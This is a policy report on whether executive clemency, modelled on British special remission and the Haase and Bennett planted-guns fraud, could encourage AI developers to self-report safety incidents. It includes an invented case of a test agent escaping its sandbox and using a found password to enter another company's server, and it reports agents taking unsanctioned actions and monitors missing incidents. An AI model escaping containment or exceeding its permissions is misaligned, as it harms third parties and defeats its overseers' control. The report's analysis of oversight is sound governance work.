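# Executive clemency for AI developers that report their own safety incidents

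## What clemency is and why it might matter for AI incidents

Regulators learn of many artificial intelligence (AI) failures only if the company that built the system reports them, and reporting can bring punishment. Executive clemency, the power of a head of state or a minister to lessen a punishment after a court has imposed it, addresses a similar problem in criminal justice. British ministers have used one form of it, special remission, to release prisoners early in return for help to the authorities. A comparable reward for AI companies might lead them to report more of their failures. It might also reduce the consequences they face for those failures, or reward them for reports that flatter them.

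A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs its tests on computers it controls and keeps the logs, so it holds the evidence when something goes wrong. Criminologists call offences that never reach the official record the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the term to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because the organisation that operates an agent also controls the record of what it did, how that record is labelled and when any of it is released. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public heard of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into, as well as from developers. But outsiders mostly notice failures that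 reach their own systems or work, and one that stays inside a developer's network may leave no trace anywhere else.

The law covers only part of this gap. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if the behaviour has caused no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. In practice, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

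Developers also have reasons to hesitate before reporting. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these facts are as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

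### Clemency and its neighbours

In Britain, clemency is exercised through the Royal prerogative of mercy, which lets the Crown, on ministers' advice, pardon an offender or reduce a criminal punishment. Canada inherited the same power, and the Government of Canada's *What is the exercise of clemency (Royal Prerogative of Mercy)?* describes it as "largely an unfettered discretionary power" for exceptional cases. The lack of rules is deliberate. In 1907 Herbert Gladstone, then Home Secretary, told the House of Commons that it was "neither desirable nor possible to lay down hard and fast rules" for using the power (quoted in the Law Gazette).

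The power has three main uses. A free pardon goes to someone who should never have been convicted; the usual test is whether the person was "morally and technically innocent". A conditional pardon replaces the sentence with a lighter one. On 8 July 2026, King Charles granted one to Ruth Ellis, who was hanged for murder in 1955, replacing her death sentence with life imprisonment (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026). The Law Gazette explained that a conditional pardon changes only the penalty, so her conviction stands. Remission reduces or cancels a sentence of detention or a monetary penalty. According to the National Archives' *Home Office: Remissions and Pardons*, a catalogue of warrants from 1887 to 1960, the usual grounds for remission are mercy and reward for assisting the authorities.

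The mention of money matters because a company can be fined but not imprisoned. Parliament extended the power to all monetary penalties in 1859. But most fines in AI law are civil or administrative, so the prerogative would rarely reach them. The useful comparison is with a minister or agency head who has similar freedom to cut a developer's fine after the event.

Three other kinds of decision can also spare an offender, and they work differently:

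- An appeal asks a court whether the conviction or sentence was right. An appellant who wins has shown an error. A prisoner who receives remission has usually shown no error at all.
- A sentencing discount, such as the reduction for a guilty plea, comes from the judge before the sentence is final. It follows published guidelines, and a defendant can complain to a higher court if the judge ignores them.
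- A prosecutor's decision not to charge comes earlier still, and leaves no conviction behind.

Clemency comes last in the sequence, from the executive and not from a court or prosecutor, and nobody is entitled to it.

### Incidents, self-reports and concealment

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly does so, or escapes the limits its developer set. The first two parts of this definition follow *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which counts both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. The third resembles a "control incident", a term from voluntary US government guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and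 that compromise the controls its operator imposed. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, that is not a control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction.

An invented example shows how the remaining terms apply. A developer tests an agent overnight on programming tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. A week later, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the agent got out and logged in to a parcel company's server with a password it had found in a file. It opened a few directories and left, and the company did not notice.

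If the developer now tells a regulator, it makes a self-report, which is a developer's report to an authority about its own incident. The self-report is voluntary if no law required it. If the managers read the engineer's note, file it and tell no one, that is concealment, which means knowingly withholding an incident or the facts that show how serious it was. It would also be concealment if the developer reported the break-in but knowingly left out that an automated monitor had flagged the agent two days earlier and staff had dismissed the alert.

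If the engineer had never opened the logs, the developer would have concealed nothing, because it would not have known about the incident. This could happen in practice. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the test runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents. Leniency for reporting cannot lead a developer to disclose an incident it has not found, but it might affect how hard the developer looks. A company that faces punishment for what it knows has a reason to leave its logs unread, and being able to report safely weakens that reason.

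### Four forms of leniency

Leniency here means any reduction in the legal consequences of a failure, whether an official grants it case by case or a fixed rule provides it. It comes in four forms. Suppose the developer in the example faces a possible fine of $1 million.

| Form | What happens to the fine | What the developer knows before it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary cut after the event | The regulator imposes $1 million; a minister or agency head later lowers it in view of the developer's help | Nothing certain, since nobody owes it a cut |
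| Fixed discount | A published rule takes off, say, half for any developer that reports within three days | The size of the cut and the conditions for it |
| Immunity | The regulator cannot fine the developer for this incident | That no fine will follow if it meets the conditions |
| Use restriction | The fine remains possible, but the regulator must prove its case without the report | That its report will not be the evidence against it |

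Clemency belongs in the first row. Its strength is that the official sees the whole case before deciding and can refuse a developer that reported late or left out the dismissed alert. But a manager deciding whether to report has to guess what an official will do months later, which is the weakness shown in the last column.

Writers on AI policy more often discuss the other three forms, which they usually call "safe harbour", though not all of them use the term in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) models its version on regimes that offer reduced penalties or immunity to organisations that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. The best-known use restriction is in American aviation, where the regulator cannot use reports to a confidential safety programme in enforcement actions,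 with certain exceptions.

Even a large cut in the regulator's fine does not stop the parcel company from suing. Only a protection that also binds the courts would address the cost of a lawsuit.

### Why outsiders want the report

Much of the value of a self-report goes to people other than the developer that files it. If the developer in the example explains how the agent left the sandbox, every other developer that uses the same software can fix the same flaw. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, exists because companies without a shared record of such failures repeat them. Its founder credits aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents. Developers already share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* states that an agreement the Forum's member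 companies signed in March 2025 has led to concrete safety improvements, though the Forum, the developers' own industry body, does not name any.

Much of this information comes from near misses, because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system that covers only serious injuries therefore misses most of the information it could collect.

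Governments, by contrast, need reports to judge how large the risk is. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what companies and governments know about the technology, and argue that real incidents can help settle political and empirical disagreements that speculation cannot. A collection of reports can also show that a risk is smaller than it looks. Hoefer gives the example of behaviour that seems alarming in a test but rarely progresses towards harm. A handful of dramatic cases is not much use for this, because working out a rate requires both the number of incidents and the total number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave both when it reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Developers hold most of the equivalent figures for their own systems.

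### Two predictions

The case for leniency starts with the fact that a developer bears the consequences of reporting an incident while others share the benefits. If a developer stays silent because reporting would harm it more than silence, then reducing that harm should bring some incidents to light. Leniency may also change what developers do well before they contact a regulator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes companies that bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites signs of this in cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason AI should be immune. On this view, the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating incidents as well as reporting them, and a developer that felt safer would record more of what it found.

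Several policy papers accept some version of the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they come with safe harbours or other incentives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes protection from legal liability arising from reporting, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) raises the idea of "good faith" credits with regulators for firms that disclose near misses. GovAI is more cautious and asks for a pilot. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. Because the Forum's members would receive the protection, its support is weak evidence that protection works, though it is decent evidence of what developers say discourages them from sharing.

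The rival prediction is that leniency weakens deterrence and rewards the companies that are best at managing what the authorities see. A developer that expects to halve its fine by reporting an incident has less reason to spend money on a stronger sandbox. Wei and Heim cite indirect evidence from Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred unsafe practices. If companies are careful partly because reporting is unpleasant, making it less unpleasant would make them less careful. But the study measured the effect of a duty to report, not of a reduced penalty, so it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

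A developer that controls the record can choose which incidents to report and when. It can report small incidents for the credit and withhold large ones, or wait until a journalist starts asking questions and then present its report as voluntary. Companies in other industries have exploited weaknesses in reporting rules. When US requirements on car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that defects existed and sent the regulator confusing answers, and one of them later recalled cars for the fault the regulator had identified. When state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. A developer could also fabricate an incident. Two British prisoners won early release in 1996 by leading the authorities to guns that their own associates had planted. A developer could probably stage a harmless escape by running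 a test in a badly built sandbox, although nothing in the public record suggests that any developer has done so.

Both predictions could come true, with more reports and more failures. A rise in self-reports therefore would not show whether developers had become more candid, because more incidents or more trivial filings would also raise the count. Better evidence of candour would be a fall in the number of serious incidents that developers knew about but outsiders uncovered, provided that outsiders kept looking just as hard.

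The value of clemency also depends a lot on why developers don't report incidents. If they fear the regulator's fine, reducing it addresses the cause. If they mainly fear private lawsuits, lost customers or inquiries by other authorities, the same reduction leads to few extra reports, and the public still bears any harm from weaker deterrence.

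## How special remission works in Britain

Special remission is the form of the Royal prerogative of mercy that lets a prisoner out early. Official documents also call it a "remission pardon". The conviction stays on the record, and no court passes a new sentence. The prisoner serves less time in custody, or, in the case of a life sentence, can seek parole sooner.

The other two forms of mercy do more. A free pardon relieves an innocent person of every penalty, and a conditional pardon substitutes a lighter sentence. Both are now rare, largely because the courts do the same job better. The UK Government's *The Governance of Britain* (2009), a review of the prerogative powers that ministers still held, links the decline of the free pardon to the growth of appeals. Parliament created a court of criminal appeal in 1907, and in 1997 a new commission began sending doubtful convictions back to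 the courts. A court can quash a conviction, after which the law presumes the person innocent, but a free pardon leaves the conviction in place. Ministers granted no free pardons between 1996 and September 2009.

In the same review, the Government expected that conditional pardons would rarely, if ever, be needed again, since Parliament had abolished the death penalty. Ministers still use them, however, as they did for Ruth Ellis in 2026. Green, in *The welcome posthumous pardon for Ruth Ellis*, calls pardons of this kind symbolic, because the person who might have benefited is dead. Special remission has a practical effect on living people, and for some of its purposes there is no other legal mechanism.

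### From the prison to the minister

The process normally starts with the prison governor, not the prisoner. The steps appear in *Sentence Calculation PF Annex A Operational Guidance*, the manual that prison staff in England and Wales use to work out release dates:

1. The governor asks the Public Protection Casework Section, a team of Ministry of Justice officials, to consider special remission.
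2. Those officials turn the request down or accept it in principle. If they accept it, they ask specialists how many days of remission the prisoner would need.
3. If the answer is less than six weeks, a senior official decides. Ministers decide if it is six weeks or more, or if the case is of exceptional interest.
4. The casework team tells the governor the result. Until then, the prison may not change any date.
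5. Prison staff file the decision with the prisoner's court warrant and calculate the new dates.

In England and Wales, the Justice Secretary, who is also the Lord Chancellor, advises the Crown on special remission. The Defence Secretary advises on people convicted under military law, and Scottish ministers do so in Scotland. Parliament has no vote because prerogative powers do not require its authority, as the House of Commons Library's *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (2023) explains.

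In the period that The National Archives catalogue covers, the Home Secretary handled special remission and issued a warrant for each grant. The catalogue also records his duty to recommend mercy whenever he is satisfied that a case justifies it. Since the duty arises only once he is satisfied, a prisoner has very little to enforce.

### How the days come off

Prison staff subtract the days of remission from the sentence and recalculate every date from the shorter sentence. Most prisoners serve only part of their sentence in custody and the rest on licence, living in the community under conditions and at risk of recall to prison. Remission therefore brings their release forward by fewer days than the number granted.

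Suppose a court imposes a sentence of 540 days and the law requires release at the halfway point, on day 270. To release the prisoner 30 days sooner, on day 240, the sentence must be cut to 480 days, which takes a grant of 60 days. If release came at the two-thirds point instead, on day 360, releasing the prisoner 30 days sooner would mean cutting the sentence to 495 days, a grant of 45. The guidance allows only the minimum needed to reach the intended date. A grant also makes the whole sentence end sooner, and officials will consider requests for this for people who have already left prison on licence.

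This arithmetic is slightly at odds with the 2009 review, in which the Government wrote that remission leaves the original sentence intact. The two are consistent if "intact" means that the court's order stands and nobody has resentenced the prisoner, even though the prison treats the sentence as shorter when it calculates dates.

### Help given to the authorities

Special remission has four usual grounds, and the closest to a company's self-report is help that a prisoner gives the authorities after sentencing. Judges have long given lighter sentences to defendants who inform on other offenders before conviction. Special remission let prisoners who helped after sentencing serve less time too. According to the UK Government, the minister asks the relevant authorities whether the information was credible, whether anyone acted on it and what came of it. Those checks failed with John Haase and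 Paul Bennett, the two prisoners who used planted guns to win their release in 1996.

Parliament moved most of this work to the courts in 2005. Section 74 of the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act lets a serving prisoner make a written agreement with a prosecutor to help with an investigation or prosecution. The prosecutor can then refer the case back to the court that passed the sentence, and a judge can reduce the sentence in view of the help. In England and Wales the same procedure is now in section 388 of the Sentencing Code, the 2020 consolidation of sentencing law. Unlike a prisoner hoping for mercy, a prisoner using this procedure has an agreement to rely on, and knows what help the prosecutor wants and that a judge will assess it. The prisoner still doesn't learn the size of the reduction in advance.

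Hardly anyone seems to use the older route now. In the five years before its 2009 review, the Government received only two applications on this ground, both from HM Revenue & Customs cases, and both failed. That leaves ministers to consider help that falls outside the statutory scheme, such as intelligence that keeps a prison safe but never leads to a prosecution.

This history counts against using clemency as a model for AI developers. A regulator would want information from a developer, and Britain has largely replaced the minister's discretion to reward prisoners for information with a procedure that they can agree to before they give it.

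A prisoner who depends on what is left of the old route may also struggle to prove that they helped the authorities. In the High Court's *R (LVM) -v- G4s Care & Justice Services (UK) Limited* (2023), the claimant was serving 23 years for drug and weapons offences. He said he had acted as a covert source and given information to the police and the prison service many times. In July 2022 he asked the director of HMP Oakwood, a prison run by G4S, to apply for mercy on his behalf. The prison's head of security refused, and the claimant argued that the refusal was irrational given how much he had helped.

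Mrs Justice Steyn refused him permission to bring the case. He had spent five months at Oakwood and had left nearly two years before the decision he was challenging. Much of the conduct he relied on was older still, and a deputy governor at another prison had already decided that reviews of his security category had taken it into account. Oakwood staff had arranged for him to speak to the police in private, so they did not know what, if anything, he had told the police or whether the police had acted on it. The judge thought it "obviously rational" for a prison in that position to say it had no basis for an application. Oakwood had passed his request to West Midlands Police, and the official guidance allows applications through the police in exceptional circumstances.

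The court did not decide whether LVM had helped anyone. The secrecy that protected him as an informant also kept the evidence from the people he needed to vouch for him. A developer could face the same problem if it reported an incident in confidence to a security agency and later wanted credit from a different regulator.

### Saving a life or preventing an escape

Conduct that prevents an escape, an injury or a death is easier to prove, because somebody usually sees it. The minister relies on evidence from the prison authorities. No statute has replaced the prerogative in these cases. In 2009 the Government described it as the only way to end a sentence early in recognition of remarkably good conduct in custody. Good behaviour can help a prisoner get parole, but a paroled prisoner is still on licence.

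Two prisoners at HMP Prescoed in south Wales earned remission this way in 2001. Mark Collerton, who had been jailed for wounding, and Andrew Good, a convicted thief, were working on the prison farm when a boar attacked the farm manager, Roger Murray, and they rescued him. BBC News' *Heroic prisoners freed as reward* (2001) gives the boar's weight as 32 stone, or about 200 kilograms. According to The Independent, it tore an 18-centimetre gash in Murray's leg and nearly severed his foot, and he needed 89 stitches. Collerton and Good each had 28 days cut from an 18-month sentence.

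Steven Gallant's case was much more prominent. In 2005 a court gave him a life sentence with a minimum term of 17 years for murdering Barrie Jackson, a former firefighter. In November 2019, on his first release on licence, Gallant was at a rehabilitation event at Fishmongers' Hall in London when Usman Khan began stabbing people. Khan killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones. Gallant confronted him with a narwhal tusk and was one of three people filmed restraining him on London Bridge. HuffPost reported that in 2020 the Queen cut Gallant's minimum term by 10 months on the advice of the Lord Chancellor, Robert Buckland.

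A life prisoner must serve a minimum term before the Parole Board can consider release. The cut brought Gallant's parole review forward, but the board would still decide whether to release him, according to BBC News' *London Bridge attack*. Merritt's father welcomed the decision, and Jackson's son called it "fair enough".

The ministry's announcement called the grant "a Royal Prerogative of Mercy" without saying which form it took, but it was almost certainly special remission. Gallant was guilty of the murder, so a free pardon made no sense, and a conditional pardon would have replaced his life sentence with a different one. The Ministry of Justice's *Prerogative of Mercy*, a written answer to Parliament, also supports this conclusion. It lists one pardon over ten years, for the codebreaker Alan Turing, and classes every other grant it counts as remission. The case only loosely fit the usual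 description of the ground for special remission, since Gallant was outside prison and protecting members of the public.

The Prescoed and Gallant cuts were both roughly 5%, with 28 days taken off 18 months and 10 months taken off 17 years. Two cases are too few to establish a standard rate, but they suggest that ministers keep the reward small even for extraordinary courage.

### Compassion and wrong release dates

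Ministers once used remission for prisoners with terminal illnesses or family tragedies. Statutes now let the Justice Secretary release a prisoner on compassionate grounds if exceptional circumstances justify it, although the High Court has noted that the prerogative power still exists. Compassionate release under statute is also uncommon. The Ministry of Justice's *Prisoners' Release* (2026) counts 28 cases from 2021 to 2025, with 11 in 2021 and three in 2025. Here too, the prison governor decides whether to forward an application to the ministry. The High Court case arose because a governor refused to forward one in December 2023.

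The remaining ground, which does not depend on merit, is a mistake over a prisoner's release. If a prison miscalculates a release date and the prisoner has been counting on it, special remission can cancel the extra time. It can also regularise the position of someone who has already been released by mistake. David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, told Parliament that prisons had recorded 262 releases in error in the year to March 2025, according to Hansard's *Prisoner Releases in Error* (2026). In each case, officials must either have the police bring the person back or seek special remission.

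The test is whether the authorities have pledged "public faith" to the prisoner so firmly that they ought to honour the mistake. The guidance lists four factors:

- how long the prisoner believed the wrong date
- what plans the prisoner made around it, such as accepting a job
- whether the prisoner knew of the error and deliberately kept quiet
- how much of the sentence would go unserved

Ministers will cancel more than two months of a sentence, or more than a quarter of it, only in very exceptional circumstances and after asking the sentencing court for its views.

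These rules give prisoners a reason not to report an error in their release date. Officials rarely grant remission for a mistake that they correct early, so a prisoner who reports the error straight away will normally serve the full term, while one who notices it and says nothing may keep the earlier date unless somebody can prove that the silence was deliberate. Because the guidance penalises concealment but doesn't reward reporting, it deters concealment only as far as officials can detect it. A rule that punished AI developers for hiding incidents but gave no credit for reporting them would have the same weakness.

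A 2007 case shows how far the courts will go in supervising these decisions. Damien Page had been sentenced to four years for robbery and a consecutive six years for offences he committed while escaping from custody. In July 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed the robbery conviction. Prison staff told him he would be released on 28 February 2007, and he believed this for more than three years. A few days before that date, staff at another prison worked out that the law required him to stay until 30 September. A judge agreed that the later date was legally correct but thought there was a compelling case for mercy. An official at the prison service refused mercy twice.

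In *Page, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2007), Mr Justice Collins held in the High Court that the second refusal was unlawful. Page had appealed against the six-year sentence while he still believed the wrong release date, so his lawyers had no reason to tell the Court of Appeal how long he would actually serve. The official had treated the case as an ordinary miscalculation and had not given proper weight to that lost opportunity. The judge sent the decision back for reconsideration when Page had about six weeks left to serve. He said it was difficult to see any good reason to keep refusing, but he did not order the release.

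This judgment shows that courts can review some refusals of mercy, so Green's statement that pardons are generally outside the scope of judicial review is a little too strong. In a 1993 ruling on the hanging of Derek Bentley, the High Court held that it could review a refusal of mercy for legal error because the prerogative was an important feature of the criminal justice system, as the Law Gazette recounts. The courts will not grant mercy themselves. In the Bentley case, the High Court also doubted whether anyone could challenge the criteria that ministers choose for a free pardon, and Collins accepted the published criteria for release-date errors as a proper guide. A prisoner can therefore win a fresh decision only if the first one rested on a legal mistake, and Collins stressed that Page's was a rare case.

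### How often ministers use it

Special remission was once fairly routine. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, lists 367 remissions in 1979, counting remissions of fines, and a note to the table includes reward for assistance among the common grounds. The later figures come from Hansard (2004) and from the written answer that mentions Turing. That answer is undated, but its previous ten years start in 2012, so it probably dates from 2022.

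| Period | Remissions granted |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 367 |
| 1985 | 141 |
| 1992 | 42 |
| 1994 | 29 |
| 1995 to 2003 | 13 in nine years |
| 2015 to about 2022 | 5 |

Most of the fall came well before section 74 took over rewards for information, so that change cannot explain it. The statutory power of compassionate release, which dates from 1991, may account for part of it. Neither set of parliamentary figures includes a reason for the drop in the total from 29 in 1994 to one in 1995.

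The counts are also incomplete. The table in Hansard shows no remissions for 2001, the year the two Prescoed prisoners went free, because the Home Office left out small rewards for good deeds in prison. In another undated answer, the Ministry of Justice told Parliament that it held no records of remission pardons from before February 2013 and that there had been none since. The count of five is consistent with this only if all five came after that answer. The recent totals also seem too low given the number of mistaken releases, unless prisons bring nearly everyone back or the ministry does not count the small grants that officials approve.

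Nobody outside government can tell whether similar acts earn similar special remissions. By convention, the Clerk of the Crown in Chancery, a senior official, announces free pardons in the *London Gazette*, the government's official newspaper, but special remissions do not appear there. Outsiders learn of one when the ministry talks to the press, as it did about Gallant, or when a prisoner goes to court. Because few prisoners hear about these rewards, the rewards are unlikely to change what many of them do.

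### What the power rewards

When ministers reward conduct today, it has already happened and other people can confirm it. At Prescoed, the man whose life the prisoners saved could describe what they did, and there was film of Gallant on the bridge. Such acts are also rare, so ministers can look closely at each one. All of this protects the state from rewarding help that never comes, but it also means the power probably prompts very little good conduct, because no prisoner can know in advance what an act will earn. Gallant said he "did not hesitate" to step in, and nothing in the reports suggests he was thinking about his sentence.

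An AI developer with an unreported incident has time to consult its lawyers, so what it expects in return for reporting matters much more than it does to a prisoner. Its regulator would also have a harder job than a prison governor who can question witnesses, because near misses are common and often the only evidence is in the developer's own logs.

The act is different too, because a developer that reports its own incident exposes its own failure. Collerton, Good and Gallant protected other people from a danger they had not caused, and prisoners who inform usually do so about somebody else's crime. The nearest equivalent in a prison would be an inmate who confesses to an undiscovered offence, and none of the four grounds for special remission covers that.

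## How two prisoners won release with planted guns

The best-documented abuse of special remission began in July 1993, when customs officers seized heroin in Liverpool and broke up a ring that smuggled the drug from Turkey. They arrested John Haase, a former armed robber, and his nephew Paul Bennett, who ran the British end. The evidence against both men was very strong, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Haase, R v* (2011). The two men decided to plead guilty and seek shorter sentences by informing on other criminals.

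The two prisoners registered as police informers and arranged delays in the case so the authorities could follow up their tips. Between October 1993 and August 1995, the tips led to 28 substantial seizures of firearms, including sub-machine guns and assault rifles. Automatic pistols turned up at Holyhead, the Welsh port for Dublin, apparently on their way to Ireland at a delicate point in the Northern Ireland peace process. A handgun found inside Strangeways prison in Manchester seemed to belong to a prisoner facing a murder trial.

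### A public sentence and a private one

On 22 August 1995, at Liverpool Crown Court, Judge David Lynch sentenced each man to 18 years in prison. He had already heard in private how much they had helped. Dawn Primarolo, the Treasury minister responsible for Customs, later told Parliament that the police, Customs, the Crown Prosecution Service and a national criminal intelligence agency had given the judge material confirming the men's co-operation (Hansard (2001)).

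Because the help came before sentencing, a judge would normally have taken it into account in court. But Lynch was also sentencing six other members of the ring, and much lighter terms for these two would have revealed to other criminals that they had informed. With the agreement of the men's lawyers, he announced the full 18 years and then told the Home Office that he would otherwise have imposed five. He was following the Sinfield case, a 1981 Court of Appeal precedent that stressed the public interest in rewarding informers this way even if they were major criminals.

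Michael Howard, then Home Secretary, advised the Crown to remit the difference. Haase and Bennett left prison on 4 July 1996, less than 11 months after Lynch sentenced them, though they had also spent two years in custody awaiting trial. The 13-year reduction was 72% of the sentence, while Steven Gallant's reduction for confronting a terrorist was about 5% of his minimum term.

The two men's convictions stood, although newspapers and MPs called their release a royal pardon. David Blunkett, a later Home Secretary, confirmed in Hansard (2004) that both men received remissions, two of the four granted in 1996, and that neither received that year's one free pardon.

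Howard defended himself on BBC radio soon after the release. The Herald's *Traffickers freed 15 years early after plea from judge* reported that he called it "a wholly exceptional case" in which he had acted at the judge's specific request, and asked whether anyone seriously thought he should have ignored it. He had a point, because Lynch had announced the 18-year sentences only to protect the two men. If Howard had refused, two apparently genuine informers would have faced 13 extra years because a judge had tried to keep them alive, and future informers would have had little reason to trust such an arrangement.

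### How the guns got there

Haase and Bennett used mobile phones in prison to direct accomplices to buy guns, hide them and report the locations, which the two men then passed to the authorities as intelligence. Johnson and Townsend (2008), in *How Drug Barons Won Royal Pardon in Jail Con*, put the cost at £1.15 million and the number of weapons at more than 150. They counted 35 planted caches, compared with the court's figure of 28 seizures. At Holyhead, the accomplices scattered Irish newspapers and cigarette ends from Dublin pubs around the car that held the guns. Haase gave directions in yards to a cache buried at a squirrel sanctuary near Liverpool.

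The men also gave the authorities some real information about professional criminals on Merseyside, but by then it was of very limited use, and the Court of Appeal found that they had never intended it to be any more useful.

It took 12 years to convict them of the fraud. Haase went back to crime, and in February 2001 another judge sentenced him to 13 years, seven of them for gun-running, The Herald reported. The next month Peter Kilfoyle, the Liverpool MP in whose constituency the heroin had been found, told the Commons he believed that Haase and Bennett had set up the caches. In 2004 Haase gave Kilfoyle an affidavit admitting it. According to Johnson and Townsend, he hoped to win release again by revealing how he had done it before. He also claimed to have bribed Paul Cook, the customs officer who handled him as an informant, and Howard. Haase later told police he had made up the affidavit's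 contents. The police found no evidence of any bribe, and an internal inquiry cleared Cook.

Much of the physical evidence came from Haase's wife, Deborah. She had photographed the caches, and tests showed that the pictures were taken with the family camera. Police also found her fingerprints on bags of bullets from Holyhead.

In November 2008, a jury convicted Haase and Bennett of conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. Haase received 22 years and Bennett 20. Deborah Haase received four years, and her friend Sharon Knowles five. In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld the two leaders' sentences. It explained that 13 years of each sentence cancelled the benefit of the fraud, and the rest, nine years for Haase and seven for Bennett, punished the conspiracy.

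Even a penalty on that scale may not deter a prisoner who expects to get away with it. In years of sentence alone, a prisoner who could avoid 13 years by risking 22 benefits on average if the chance of exposure is below about 59%. Haase might never have faced trial if he had not tried to sell the story of his fraud.

### Why the checks failed

Cook wrote to Lynch that the information was "genuine and 100 per cent accurate". The two men were right about where the guns were, but that did not show who had put them there. Investigators needed to trace the owners to find out, and they caught nobody. A 2005 New Statesman column pointed out that the weapons were always in abandoned cars or derelict houses, with no suspect nearby.

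In 1998, a Home Office minister was "unable to say" whether the two prisoners' help had led to any arrests or convictions (Hansard, 1998). In 2001, Primarolo confirmed in a written answer that neither man had given evidence in any Customs prosecution (Hansard, 2001).

Four bodies had vouched for the men, but their endorsements may have amounted to little more than one, because Kilfoyle described the gun seizures as the key supporting evidence. Howard relied on Lynch, who had relied on the agencies. Kilfoyle told the Commons that some of Cook's own colleagues were outraged by the recommendation. He also asked why Customs had not worked with Merseyside Police on the caches, and suggested that the force might have recognised a set-up.

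The Home Secretary was supposed to be a separate check. In Hansard (2004), the Home Office minister Paul Goggins said that a Home Secretary who receives such a request should check the information with every authority involved before asking the judge how large a reduction would be right. Goggins did not say whether Howard had done this. Howard's public defence did not mention that he could have delayed the decision while he asked how many people the police had arrested over the guns.

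Almost everyone involved had a reason to believe the tips. Kilfoyle said "everyone was obviously a winner": the prisoners gained credibility, the officers could present the guns as successes, and the press had good news about organised crime. An official who questioned the seizures would have been challenging results that made several agencies look good.

There was good reason for secrecy, because criminals kill informers, but it made the fraud harder to uncover because people who knew Liverpool well could not examine the claims. When Kilfoyle was about to discuss the release on television, Howard telephoned and asked him not to, saying that it would endanger the men's lives, and Kilfoyle agreed. Howard said publicly that the information had given "quite enormous and unique assistance" but that he could not reveal any of it. Haase and Bennett were living openly in Liverpool without publicly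 funded protection, and they later spoke publicly about their own remission. Ministers still refused to confirm that either had been an informant.

Official reviews didn't expose the fraud either. Customs re-examined its handling of the case and decided it had acted appropriately. Charles Clarke, a Home Office minister, said in Hansard's *Haase Case* that he had commissioned a review of the prerogative partly because of Haase. The Government never published it, and according to Hansard (2002) it led to no significant change. Goggins later disclosed one of its conclusions, that ministers should not normally use the prerogative to reward information the judge already knew about at sentencing. The review allowed rare exceptions, and Goggins's example was an informer sentenced in open court alongside co-defendants, as Haase and Bennett had been.

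### What an AI developer could copy

Haase and Bennett controlled the evidence of their own helpfulness. A developer controls most of the evidence about its own incidents, so it could mislead a regulator in similar ways.

Staging an incident is the closest match to planting guns, but it would often be pointless. The planted guns earned the two men credit against a different offence, heroin dealing. If a regulator reduces only the fine for the reported incident, a developer gains nothing by staging one, because it would otherwise face no fine. Staging becomes worthwhile if the credit carries over to other cases. If a regulator treated frequent reporting as a sign of good character and went easier on the developer after a serious failure, a developer could build up credit by arranging harmless escapes and reporting them.

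It could also do so with real incidents that don't matter much, which is safer because the reports would be true. Haase and Bennett used stale information about Merseyside criminals in this way. "Good faith" credits for near misses, an idea already in the policy literature, would be open to both tactics unless the regulator judged the value of each report.

Describing a serious incident as a minor one is probably the greater danger, because a developer can benefit from it even if the credit applies only to that incident. In the earlier example of the agent that broke into a parcel company's server, the developer could report the break-in but leave out the alert that its staff had dismissed. The regulator could check the report against the parcel company's records and find every detail correct, because only the developer's own records would show the alert. Like the police who found the guns,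 the regulator would have confirmed what it was told without learning the most important fact.

### Accusing others and admitting fault

The comparison fails because an informant accuses other people, who suffer if the accusation is false. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The miscarriages of justice that have involved prison informants* (2012) describes a prisoner named Wild who testified against other men and won early release. He admitted 20 years later that he had fabricated his evidence. In another case, an informant named Ricky Forde told a jury that two men had confessed to him in prison to murdering a Cardiff newsagent. They and a third man spent 11 years in jail before the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions.

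A developer that reports its own agent for breaking into another company's server gives the victim and the regulator evidence against itself. It has little reason to invent the incident, so a regulator can usually give its admission more weight than a prisoner's tip. But that extra credibility covers only what the developer admits, and a company can confess to the break-in while leaving out an alert it dismissed.

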